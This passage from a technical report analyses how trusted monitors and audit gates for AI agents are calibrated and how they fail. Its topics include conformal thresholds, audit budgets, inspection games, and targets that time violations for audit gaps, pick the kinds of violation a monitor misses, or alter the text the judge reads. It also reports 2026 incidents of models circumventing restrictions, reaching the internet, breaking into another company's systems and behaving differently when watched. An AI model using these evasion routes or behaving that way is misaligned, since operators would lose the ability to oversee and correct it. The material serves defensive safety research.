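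By this formula, operators need a miss rate of about 0.5% to keep the probability that any of ten violations passes to 5%. One of Ray's simulations uses an artificial judge whose scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for compliant actions and 2.5 for violations, both with a standard deviation of 1. With this judge, a 5% limit for a single violation means flagging about 20% of compliant actions, and the same limit for ten violations means flagging about 53%.

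### Calibrating the threshold

So far we have assumed that the operators know the miss rate at every threshold, but in practice they have only a sample of known violations. Ray sets the threshold by *conformal calibration*, a statistical method that gives a guarantee without assuming a particular distribution of scores. Suppose the operators have n known violations and are willing to miss a share τ of future ones.

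1. They score the known violations with the trusted model and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. They calculate (n + 1)τ and round it down to a whole number k.
3. They set the threshold θ to the k-th lowest score and block every action that scores θ or more.
4. If k is zero, they block everything.

With 99 known violations and τ = 5%, k is 5, so the gate blocks every action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest violation. The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means a new violation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100 scores. The new violation has at most a 5% chance of getting through, because it must rank among the lowest five to do so.

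The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the scores. It would hold even if the trusted model assigned them at random, but the gate would then also block about 95% of compliant emails. The certificate limits only the miss rate, so operators have to measure the false-alarm rate separately.

To limit the risk over a whole run of H actions, Ray sets τ = δ/H, where δ is the probability operators accept that at least one violation passes. The probabilities of the separate misses then add up to at most δ. This bound holds even if the misses are not independent, whereas the formula 1 − (1 − β)ᴴ assumes independence. In Ray's simulation of 20-step runs with the artificial judge, calibrating for a 5% risk resulted in violations in 4.9% of runs.

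Small values of τ require many known violations. If (n + 1)τ is less than one, k is zero and the gate blocks everything. A 5% limit over a run of ten actions requires at least 199 known violations, and a 1% limit requires 999. When Ray applied a 5% limit to single actions, he had 35 violations and used half of them for calibration, just short of the 19 he needed. The gate therefore blocked everything with all 23 judges he tested. He considers such certificates vacuous because a gate can block every email without using a judge.

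Calibrating on whole runs reduces the number of examples needed. The operators take the lowest-scoring violation from each past run and apply the same method to those scores, with τ = δ. They then need only 19 runs for a 5% limit, however long the runs are. However, the method requires whole runs to be exchangeable, including in how many violations each contains and how similar those violations are.

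More data doesn't help if some violations look entirely ordinary to the monitor. In the example with four scores, 5% of violations receive the lowest score, as do 80% of compliant emails. If the operators set τ well below 5%, the threshold will almost certainly fall to the lowest score once the sample is large enough, and the gate will again block everything. The only remedy is a monitor that separates those violations from compliant emails.

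The certificate also holds only on average over the possible calibration samples. One set of 99 violations may contain unusually obvious cases, which would make the threshold too high. If the violations are independent draws and no two scores are equal, about 9% of such samples lead to a true miss rate above 8%, even though the average is 5%. Operators who calibrate only once can't tell from the certificate whether their sample is one of these.

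The guaranteed miss rate is also an average over kinds of violation. Suppose 4% of the known violations are emails that hide personal data inside an image, and the trusted model never detects them. The gate can miss all of these emails and still keep its overall miss rate below 5%. The certificate is valid as long as such emails make up about 4% of future violations. If an untrusted model wrote only emails of this kind, it would break the exchangeability assumption, and every violation would get through.

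## How much does a limited audit budget add?

### Why most flags are false alarms

About 93% of the emails that the illustrative monitor flags are compliant. The figure depends on the *base rate*, the share of all actions that violate the policy, which in the example is one in a thousand. If π is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are violations = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

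With π = 0.001, c = 0.8 and f = 0.01, the share is about 7%. A monitor that caught every violation would raise it only to 9%. One that still missed 20% of violations but flagged just 0.1% of compliant emails would raise it to 44%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users whose machines write a million log records a day. If there are two attempted break-ins a day and each leaves ten records, two events in every 100,000 are hostile. If a detector catches both and flags one harmless event in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it instead flags one harmless event in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of its alarms are real. People often forget the base rate when they estimate such figures,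 an error called the *base-rate fallacy*.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a detector more than missed break-ins do. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times what his site could tolerate, although the best came close to his requirement.

The base rate also affects the emails that the monitor doesn't flag. About one in 5,000 of them is a violation, compared with one in 1,000 before screening. A reviewer who picked unflagged emails at random to look for the two missed violations would have to read nearly 5,000 for each one found.

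Operators can be more confident that an alarm is real if they wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 accounts belong to intruders, and a detector with the illustrative error rates scores each session. After one flag, an account has a 7% chance of belonging to an intruder. After flags on two sessions in a row, the chance is 86% if the two verdicts are independent. But waiting gives the intruder another session, and it doesn't help when a single email does its damage immediately.

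### Which emails to audit

With a budget of 50 audits, a reviewer who picks at random from all 10,000 emails finds an average of 0.05 violations, or one in every twenty such batches. A reviewer who picks at random from the emails the monitor flagged finds an average of 3.7, about 74 times as many.

A reviewer finds even more violations by ranking the emails by score. In the earlier example with four scores, about 25 emails score "very high", and five of them are violations. Another 83 score "high", and three of those are violations. The table shows how many violations a reviewer finds on average under three ways of choosing which emails to review.

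| Emails audited | Random choice from all emails | Random choice from flagged emails, then from the rest | Highest scores first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.025 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 108 | 0.11 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 9.5 |

With the ranking, the reviewer finds one violation for every five emails in the first 25 audits, one for every 28 in the next 83, and about one for every 1,300 after that. Ranking makes no difference at a budget of 108 audits, because the reviewer then reads every flagged email regardless of order.

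If every flag needs an audit, the budget also fixes the threshold. The monitor can't flag more emails than the reviewer can read, so with N emails and a budget of B,

N × (πc + (1 − π)f) ≤ B.

A budget of 50 audits per 10,000 emails keeps the false-alarm rate below about 0.5%, so only the far left of the ROC curve is usable. In the four-score example, the best usable operating point catches 59% of violations and flags 0.44% of compliant emails. The unusable part of the curve contributes nearly all of the area under the curve (AUC). Monitors A and B from the earlier comparison both have an AUC of 0.9. With 50 audits, Monitor A leads the reviewer to eight of the ten violations. Monitor B flags about 2,000 emails, and auditing 50 of them finds an average of 0.25 violations.

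The operators must also decide what happens to flagged emails that nobody has time to read. Suppose the monitor flags and holds 108 emails, and the reviewer reads the 50 with the highest scores. If the software sends the other 58, the scheme stops 5.9 violations and blocks no compliant email. If the software blocks them, the scheme stops all eight flagged violations but also blocks about 56 compliant emails.

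In that second arrangement, the monitor alone would have stopped the eight violations. The audits only release compliant emails, so the reviewer should start with the flagged emails least likely to be violations. Auditing 50 emails with "high" scores releases about 48 compliant ones, while starting with the highest scores releases 44. Extra audits catch more violations only if unaudited emails would be sent.

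### Monitors that look away

Enforcement theory has a formal counterpart to checking only a sample. A *lazy controller* is an execution monitor that regularly pauses its observation of the target. This uses fewer resources than constant observation, but the monitor can miss a violation during a gap. The designers choose the greatest risk they will accept and use it to calculate how long each gap can last.

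If each action has an independent probability h of being a violation, a gap of t actions contains at least one violation with probability

1 − (1 − h)ᵗ.

With h = 0.001, as in the email example, a controller that tolerates a 5% risk can leave gaps of 51 emails, and one that tolerates a 1% risk can leave gaps of 10. Designers who know which actions are possible but not how likely they are can plan for the worst case. For example, if no single transfer can exceed $100, the assistant can't break its $1,000 daily cap in its first ten transfers. A controller could ignore those ten at no risk, as long as it can read the running total when it resumes monitoring.

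*Selective Monitoring* studies a similar problem for a program modelled as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current state. Sending every event to the monitor slows the program down, so the aim is to choose which events the monitor should observe.

A lazy controller must decide when to look without seeing the actions it skips. Operators with a trusted model have an advantage because the model scores every email, and they can use the scores to choose which few to audit. But both methods rely on assumptions about the target. The 5% risk is correct only if violations are no more common during the gaps in observation than outside them, and a target that could predict the gaps could commit all its violations then.

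### Auditing someone who plans around the audits

*Inspection games* are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and another party that may want to break the rules and chooses when to do so. The field began with arms-control problems in the 1960s, according to *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995). One of its main applications is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

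*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) added a punishment that the auditor sets. Its main example is a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. The hospital commits to a fine and a probability of auditing each record, and an employee who knows both picks the response that benefits them most. The paper assumes that the policy is public because an audit scheme, like a cipher, should work even when everyone knows its design. The random draws stay secret.

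Take a hospital that can audit access to one of two records each week. Looking up a celebrity's record is worth $600 to a dishonest employee, and looking up a neighbour's is worth $200. If the hospital audits the record the employee opened, the employee loses that gain and pays a fine of $400. For a gain g, a fine L and an audit probability p, the employee expects

(1 − p)g − pL.

Snooping doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which happens when p is at least g / (g + L). The hospital must therefore audit the celebrity's record at least 60% of the time and the neighbour's at least 33% of the time. These add up to 93%, so one audit a week is enough. Splitting the audits equally would fail, because the employee could expect to make $100 from the celebrity's record.

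The next table shows the split that leaves the employee with the least to gain for three sizes of fine.

| Fine | Audits of the celebrity's record | Audits of the neighbour's record | Employee's expected gain from either record |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 62.5% | 37.5% | −$25 |
| $200 | 66.7% | 33.3% | $67 |
| None | 75% | 25% | $150 |

The audits deter the employee only with the $400 fine. Without a fine, no split can deter the employee, because a caught employee is no worse off than an honest one. The audits still catch some violations, but they don't reduce the number attempted.

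By the same reasoning, k audits can protect n records only if the required audit probabilities, g / (g + L) for each record, add up to no more than k. This condition is also sufficient if any auditor can examine any record. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for auditors who lack the expertise or authority to examine some records, which can make deterrence impossible even when the condition is met. A bigger fine reduces the number of audits needed, but Blocki and colleagues treat fines as harmful to the hospital too, since a fearful workplace may be less productive.

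At an audit probability of exactly 60%, snooping on the celebrity and behaving honestly are worth the same to the employee. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) assumes that people who are indifferent between two options choose the one that is worse for the auditor, so the hospital has to audit slightly more than 60% of the time. The paper proves that some games of this kind have no exactly optimal policy, although its algorithm can get as close to optimal as the auditor likes.

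They also find that an auditor gains nothing by waiting to see everyone's reports before setting the audit probabilities. Their proof assumes a large population in which no individual can change the overall pattern of reports. An untrusted model that writes all 10,000 emails controls the whole pattern, so the result doesn't apply.

### What deterrence would require of a model

Deterring a violation requires a penalty of at least (1 − p)/p times the gain, where p is the chance that the violation is audited. If the operators audit 50 of the assistant's 10,000 emails at random, p is 0.5%, and the penalty must be 199 times the gain. If they audit by score, the average chance that a violation is audited is 59%, and a penalty of 0.7 times the gain would be enough.

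The audits behind that average are unevenly distributed. Under the ranking, an email with a "low" score has no chance of an audit, so no penalty could deter a target that knew its violation would score low. Moving ten of the 50 audits to a random sample of the remaining emails would raise the chance to about one in a thousand, and deterrence would then require a penalty about a thousand times the gain.

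Audits can deter violations only if being caught carries a penalty for the target and the target changes its behaviour to avoid that penalty. A hospital employee who fears a fine meets both conditions. An employee who opens the wrong record by mistake doesn't meet the second, because a fine can't deter an unintended action. Operators can withdraw an AI model after a confirmed violation, but this deters the model only if the prospect of withdrawal affects which actions it takes. Inspection games assume, without showing, that the inspected party responds to penalties in this way. If the model doesn't, operators should value their audits only for the violations they stop or reveal.

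Where deterrence does work, the number of violations found is a poor measure of an audit. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) calls an inspection system effective if the other party's best strategy is to obey the rules. A perfectly effective system would find no violations. But a reviewer who finds none in 50 emails can't tell from that alone whether the model is complying or the reviewer is looking in the wrong places.

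### A budget that runs out

If the target can see the audits, it can also count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who must spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of days. The smallest case has two days and one inspection. The target intends at most one violation, and it gains 1 if the violation succeeds and loses 1 if it is caught.

The inspector's best plan is to inspect on the first day with probability 1/3 and otherwise on the second.

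- If the target violates on the first day, it succeeds with probability 2/3 and is caught with probability 1/3, for an expected gain of 1/3.
- If it waits, there is a 1/3 chance that it sees the inspector use up the inspection. It can then violate safely on the second day. Otherwise it complies and gains nothing, so its expected gain is again 1/3.

An even split between the days would be worse for the inspector, because a target that waited would have a safe second day half the time. But if the target couldn't see whether an audit had happened, an even split would reduce its expected gain to zero. Hiding the audit is therefore worth as much to the inspector as the target's expected gain.

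In longer games, von Stengel shows that an inspector who commits to a random schedule can make the other party comply until the inspections run out, after which the other party can violate freely. The best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the other party intends, provided that the penalty for each violation is a fixed multiple of the gain from it. This helps in practice because an inspector rarely knows about undetected violations.

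Operators can avoid a safe period at the end by selecting each email for audit independently with probability 0.5%. Past audits then give the assistant no information about future ones. The number of audits would average 50 per 10,000 emails but often differ from that by seven or more, so the reviewer would need some spare time.

### Before or after the action takes effect

A reviewer with 50 audits finds 5.9 violations, but can prevent them only if the software holds the emails until the reviewer has finished. If the emails have already gone out, the reviewer can detect the violations but not stop them, and auditing helps only through what the operators do next.

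Suppose the assistant attempts one violation a day, the audit has an independent 59% chance of finding each one, and the operators withdraw the assistant after the first one found. If the audit finishes each day before the emails go out, an average of 0.7 violations get through. If it finishes later the same day, the average is 1.7, because the violation it finds has also gotten through. If the results take another week, seven more violations get through.

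Hospitals sometimes accept this drawback deliberately, because holding a request until a reviewer approves it might harm the patient. Blocki and colleagues mention "break the glass" policies, which let staff override an access rule in an emergency and have an auditor check afterwards whether they had good reason. Such a policy relies on staff who would regret being caught misusing it.

Audits after the event are more useful against violations that continue until someone finds them, such as a slow diversion of money. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a case that fits a company with a complete audit every four weeks and one extra audit at the end of week 1, 2 or 3. Without the extra audit, a violation that begins at the start can run for four weeks. If the extra audit always comes at the end of week 2, a well-timed violation can still run for two weeks. The best plan is to choose weeks 1, 2 and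 3 with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A violation then lasts an average of at most 11/6 weeks, or about 13 days, whenever it starts. The violator is better off complying if the penalty exceeds what they would gain in that time.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

All these calculations assume a reviewer who judges every audited action correctly. Suppose instead the reviewer recognises 80% of violations and mistakes 2% of compliant emails for violations. With 50 audits of the highest-scoring emails, the reviewer confirms an average of 4.7 real violations and 0.9 false ones, so 84% of the confirmed violations are real. With 50 audits chosen at random from all emails, the reviewer confirms an average of 0.04 real violations and 1.0 false ones, so only 4% are real. The low base rate of violations causes the same problem for a human reviewer as for the monitor.

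Reviewer error can also defeat deterrence. In the hospital example, the required audit probabilities add up to 93% with a perfect auditor and a $400 fine. An auditor who overlooks one violation in five has to examine each record more often to create the same risk of detection, so the probabilities add up to 117%, which is more than one audit a week can cover. Wrongful fines weaken deterrence further because they reduce the reward for behaving honestly.

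Fatigue is harder to quantify. When Axelsson wrote, nobody had run experiments on how many false alarms people can tolerate in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. From these he concluded that most operators would lose faith in an alarm system if half its alarms were false, and he thought a security officer would probably ignore such a system. Of the illustrative monitor's flags, 93% are false. Reviewers who expect to find violations may behave differently from staff with other duties, but Axelsson's evidence gives no reason to assume that they stay attentive.

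If a reviewer's accuracy falls as the workload grows, the reviewer can find fewer violations with a larger audit budget. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of violations when reading 50 emails a day but only 60% when reading 108. The reviewer would find 5.3 violations on average by reading the top 50 flagged emails, but only 4.8 by reading all 108. These accuracy figures are invented. Operators would need to measure their own, which they could do by adding known violations to the review queue, although each one would take the place of a real audit.

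## What changes when the monitored system responds to the monitor?

### Every possible target, or only the cases in the test

A program that checks the transfer cap enforces it whatever the assistant does. Even if the assistant splits a payment into small parts, waits until late in the day or answers each refusal with a new proposal, the program compares every transfer with the running total before releasing it. Ray's definition of soundness covers all these cases. Ray represents a target as a function from what the gate has released or blocked so far to the next proposal, and soundness requires the gate's output to comply for every such function. The proof doesn't use the probability of any proposal, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which actions the target chooses.

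Other work on enforcement sets the same requirement. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) calls a monitor sound if, for every process, the process and monitor together satisfy the policy. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) illustrates soundness with three example systems, but notes that showing it requires considering all systems.

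A measured miss rate is an average over the violations in a test. If a share wⱼ of them are of kind j, and the monitor misses a share mⱼ of that kind, then

overall miss rate = Σ wⱼ × mⱼ.

The testers choose the shares wⱼ during testing, but the shares depend on the target once the monitor is in use. In the earlier example of a model that chose between two methods, the overall miss rate was 20%, but it would be 80% if the model used only the method that the monitor rarely catches.

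Timing can have the same effect. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of violations early in a run and 50% late in it, when it works from a summary of a long trace. If three-quarters of the test cases come early, the overall miss rate is again 20%, but the monitor would miss 50% of violations by a target that violates the policy only late in a run. This could happen without any plan by the target, if it makes most of its mistakes late in a run.

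Differences of this size occur in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that one monitor missed at most 0.5% of harmful actions in one set of cases and up to 23% in another, according to *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

### A block changes what comes next

Blocking an action usually affects the monitored system's later proposals. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents, explains that this is hard to avoid because operators can restore an agent to its state before the blocked action only if they have access to its context, the text it is working from. Without that access, the monitor has to tell the agent about the refusal, or the agent will carry on as if the action had taken effect.

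The monitor's record also needs to distinguish attempted actions from those that took effect, a distinction made in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026). Suppose a monitor enters a permanent "violated" state as soon as the assistant proposes an email to an unapproved recipient. Even if the monitor blocks the email, it will refuse everything the assistant proposes afterwards. Resetting the monitor after each block is unsafe because it could erase the record that the user has revoked the assistant's access. The monitor can avoid both problems by checking each proposal against the actions that have taken effect and keeping blocked attempts in a separate log.

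A fallible judge that blocks one proposal may miss a violation in any later one, so operators who rely on such a judge need to know what the target will propose after a block.

### Two systems that look identical in tests

Ray proves that operators can't always learn this from ordinary test data. He compares two systems, A and B, that each make two proposals:

1. In both systems, the first proposal violates the policy with probability q.
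2. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second always complies.
3. If the gate blocks the first proposal, A's second proposal complies, while B's violates the policy with probability p.

The judge gives every proposal the same score, so its test results are identical for A and B. The two systems also behave identically when nobody blocks anything.

Now suppose the operators want no violations at all. The gate can't distinguish a violating first proposal from a compliant one, so it has to block the first proposal in both systems. It can then allow A's second proposal, but it has to block B's as well. The average number of compliant proposals it blocks is

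- 1 − q for system A
- (1 − q) + (1 − p) for system B.

With q = 10% and p = 30%, the gate blocks 0.9 compliant proposals per run of A and 1.6 per run of B. More data on scores and unmonitored runs cannot reveal this difference, because those data are the same for both systems. To detect it, the operators have to block some proposals and observe what happens.

A useful judge can have the same problem as one whose scores never vary. Suppose the illustrative monitor screens both systems, q is 10%, and B's second proposal always violates the policy after a block. In system A, a violation gets through in 2% of runs. In system B, the same 2% get through on the first proposal, but the monitor also blocks the first proposal in 8.9% of runs and misses a fifth of the violations that follow, which brings the total to about 3.8% of runs.

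### When a block is worth its cost

If operators know how the target responds to blocks, they can include the response in the decision. Ray's rule uses four quantities:

- p is the probability that the current proposal violates the policy, given everything the gate has observed in the run.
- w is the cost of blocking a compliant proposal.
- λ is the cost of letting a violation through.
- Γ is the expected cost of the rest of the run after a block, minus the expected cost after allowing the proposal.

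Blocking costs w(1 − p) on average, plus the later costs that follow a block. Allowing the proposal costs λp, plus the later costs that follow from that. Blocking is therefore the better choice exactly when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ.

Suppose a wrongly blocked email costs $20 and a leak costs $5,000. If blocking has no effect on the rest of the run, Γ is zero and the gate should block any email with at least a 0.4% chance of being a violation. If a block tends to provoke further risky proposals and adds $100 to the expected later costs, the threshold rises to 2.4%. If a block instead lowers those costs by $100, for instance because it ends a dangerous line of work, the gate should block even an email that certainly complies.

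Ray's small retry model shows how the rule works. 40% of first proposals score high, and 80% of those violate the policy. The other 60% score low, and 20% of those violate it. Allowing a proposal ends the run. If the first proposal is blocked, the second violates the policy 60% of the time when the first scored high and 2% of the time when it scored low. The next table compares four possible rules.

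| What the gate blocks | Runs in which a violation passes | Compliant proposals blocked per run |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring first proposals only | 36% | 0.08 |
| High-scoring first proposals and the retries that follow them | 12% | 0.24 |
| All first proposals, and retries after a high score | 1.2% | 0.72 |
| Everything | 0% | 1.31 |

For a limit of 5%, the rule with 12% is too risky and the rule with 1.2% is stricter than necessary. The best plan chooses between them at random at the start of each run, using the stricter rule 65% of the time. As reported earlier, this plan blocks 0.55 compliant proposals per run, compared with 1.14 for the best plan that applies one fixed threshold to every score.

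The two rules in this mixture differ only in how they treat a low-scoring first proposal. If w is 1, the 5% limit corresponds to a λ of about 4.44. The left side of the formula is then 4.44 × 0.2 − 0.8, or about 0.09. After a block, the gate will allow the retry, which has a 2% chance of being a violation, so Γ is 4.44 × 0.02, which is also about 0.09. Blocking and allowing a low-scoring first proposal are therefore equally good, so the gate can mix them.

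Ray proves that a mixture of at most two rules is always enough in a finite model of this sort, and that linear programming can find the best mixture. But the model must specify how the target responds to every possible block, and nobody has such a specification for a real AI agent.

### Running the agent with the gate in place

Operators can still measure how particular gates perform by running the agent with them. Ray did this with a 7-billion-parameter model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out an instruction that an outsider had planted in the material it was working with. Ray ran 949 episodes with no gate and 949 with each of two gates, which used different judges and thresholds.

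| | No gate | Strict gate (3-billion-parameter judge) | Light gate (7-billion-parameter judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 45 (4.7%) | 4 (0.4%) | 30 (3.2%) |
| Proposed tool calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks, but it also blocked more than three-quarters of the agent's attempted actions. This drawback was clearest in the 560 episodes of office work. No attack succeeded in any of them, even without a gate, yet the strict gate blocked 85% of calls there and reduced the task completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. Across all tasks, the light gate's effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

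A gate that blocks so many calls would stop many attacks even if its judge chose at random. If every attack depended on a single call, randomly blocking the same share of calls in each type of task would have let through about 14 of the 45 attacks. The strict gate let through four, so its judge probably helped.

Static test scores predicted these results poorly. In those tests, a 9-billion-parameter judge separated violations from compliant instructions much better than the strict gate's judge, with an AUC of 0.92 against 0.73 on banking and 0.84 against 0.44 on messaging. When the agent was running, none of the three thresholds Ray tried for the larger judge significantly reduced attacks, while the strict gate cut them from 12 to none on banking and from 25 to three on messaging. The strict gate did better partly because it blocked far more calls. The static tests were also small, with nine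 violations for banking and five for messaging, and they used written instructions instead of tool calls.

Ray then reran the 389 episodes of banking, messaging and travel tasks and compared the outcomes one by one. Without a gate, 38 attacks succeeded, compared with nine under the strict gate. Four attacks succeeded both times, 34 succeeded only without the gate, and five succeeded only with it. Ray concludes that blocking some calls changed what the agent did next, which led to a different attack.

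The five cases are weaker evidence than Ray suggests. The same 389 episodes produced 45 successful attacks in his earlier run without a gate and 38 in this one, a difference he attributes to randomness in the software that ran the model. Some of the five cases may also be due to randomness. Comparing a second run without a gate to the first in the same way would show how many such cases to expect by chance. Ray's result about the pair of systems is mathematical, so it doesn't depend on this experiment, but the experiment doesn't show how often a block causes an attack in practice.

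### When the judge reads something different

A target can also change the judge's score without changing the action itself, because it writes much of the text that the judge reads. Ray gives a limit on the damage. Suppose the operators have calibrated their threshold on known violations, by the conformal method, to keep the chance that any violation passes in a run to at most δ. If the text then changes, the limit becomes

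P(at least one violation passes) ≤ min(1, δ + Hη).

H is the number of actions in the run. η is the most that the miss rate can rise, at any threshold, when the judge's text changes by a limited amount but the action and its effect stay the same.

Calibration keeps the average miss rate for each action to at most δ/H. The altered text adds at most η, so the miss rate for each action is at most δ/H + η. Adding this up over H actions gives a limit of δ + Hη, which the table shows for δ = 5%.

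| Increase in miss rate (η) | 1 action | 10 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 6% | 15% |
| 1% | 6% | 15% | 100% |
| 10% | 15% | 100% | 100% |

At a limit of 100%, the calibration no longer guarantees anything, though the monitor may still catch a violation. The smallest significant increase Ray measured with altered text was 20 percentage points, which is enough to remove the guarantee in a run of five actions.

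If operators know η and it is smaller than δ/H, they can restore the original guarantee by calibrating each action to a miss rate of δ/H − η. With δ = 5% and ten actions, the usual target is 0.5% per action. If η is 0.2%, the target becomes 0.3%, and the smallest usable set of known violations grows from 199 to 333. For Ray's artificial judge with bell-shaped scores, the false-alarm rate rises from about 53% to about 60%. If η is 0.5% or more, this method has to block every action.

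η is hard to determine. Testing a thousand altered texts shows that η is at least the largest increase among them, but the guarantee requires an upper bound that also covers untested texts. The formula also still assumes exchangeability, as the calibration does, and that assumption would fail if being blocked led the target to a kind of violation that the sample didn't contain.

A model's written reasoning might become less useful to a monitor over time even if the model isn't trying to mislead the monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, gives several reasons this might happen. For example, developers may reward shorter answers during training, which encourages the model to compress its reasoning.

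### Are worst-case assumptions too pessimistic?

One objection to worst-case limits is that present models don't behave like worst-case targets, and several findings from 2026 support it. AISI tested whether two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research, and neither spontaneously tried to. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, describes an experiment that reduced the model's awareness of being tested. The model then cooperated more with harmful requests, but it still misbehaved less than two earlier models did under normal conditions.

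Monitors have also caught real incidents. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of an earlier incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In the replay, its new monitors raised an alert more than 30 hours before the break-in.

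These are the company's own figures, and the replay is a weaker test than live monitoring. The agents' actions are fixed in a recording, but a live alert would have led to an intervention, and the agents might have responded to it. The replay shows that the monitors could have detected the incident early, but not what would have happened after an alert.

Good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret. AISI says it can't rule out that the models acted differently because they recognised the tests, and it tried only a limited number of scenarios. Anthropic describes the failure rates from its audits as rough estimates, because its researchers deliberately searched for failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models. Tests can overstate or understate how well a model behaves. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a news report on OpenAI's testing methods,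 mentions a study in which models that reasoned more about how they were being assessed followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

The objection is weakest in assuming that only a hostile model would respond to a monitor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. When it met a restriction, it often kept looking for another way to complete the task it had been given, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, added a monitor that follows each run as a whole, and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

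Monitoring may also become harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make AI models possible to monitor and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on this work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them, although AISI still considers monitoring useful. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) doesn't accept catching each new attempt as a medium- or long-term solution, and thinks operators should use the incidents to find the underlying problem instead of patching them one at a time.

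Even if a worst-case target is unlikely, it can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the assistant attempts ten violations in 10,000 emails and the monitor misses two, and a 1% chance that it attempts 1,000 violations of a kind that the monitor misses 80% of the time. The expected number of missed violations is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 800, or about ten, and eight of those ten come from the unlikely case. These numbers are invented, and a smaller probability or fewer attempts would reduce the unlikely case's share. But operators who accept the objection still need to estimate both the probability and the number of attempts before they can rely on the average.

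The average suits honest mistakes better, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes among the things monitors must detect. A model that misreads an address doesn't choose the error its monitor is most likely to miss. For these errors, a rate measured on recent, representative work is a reasonable forecast until the model, its tasks or the monitor's interventions change.

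## What catch rates did evaluations from 2023 to 2025 find?

Published catch rates for AI monitors range from almost zero to 100%, sometimes within a single document. The same monitor can catch most violations in one test and few in another. The evaluations from 2023 to 2025 did not produce one figure that applies to trusted monitoring in general, and more detailed evidence from 2026 helps explain why.

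### How to read a catch rate

Readers can compare two catch rates only if they know four things about each test:

- how many compliant actions the monitor flagged, or how many audits the operators could afford
- whether the test counted single actions or whole tasks
- who produced the violations, and whether they were trying to get past the monitor
- how many violations the test contained

Counting whole tasks usually gives a higher catch rate, because the monitor has several chances to flag each task, as in the earlier example of ten violations in one run. It usually gives a higher false-alarm rate too.

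The number of violations determines how precise the rate is. Ray and OpenAI both report *Wilson intervals*, which give a range of plausible values for the true rate. If a monitor misses a share m of n violations, the interval runs between the two values of

(m + z²/2n ± z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

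| Misses | Measured miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 18% to 23% |

A monitor that catches all 100 violations in a test may still have a true miss rate of up to about 3%. With a 3% miss rate, it would catch all 100 with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

These calculations treat every attempt as independent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models while a monitor screened their actions. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent results, and the bound would be about 4%. The test is also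 weak evidence about the monitor, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it.

An interval around a catch rate accounts only for sampling error within one collection of violations. It doesn't account for a target that produces violations of another kind.

### What the early evaluations measured

Ray cites two 2024 papers on AI control. Greenblatt and colleagues studied trusted monitoring with a limited audit budget. Griffin and colleagues analysed AI control as a game and used the monitor's ROC curve to calculate the tradeoff between safety and usefulness.

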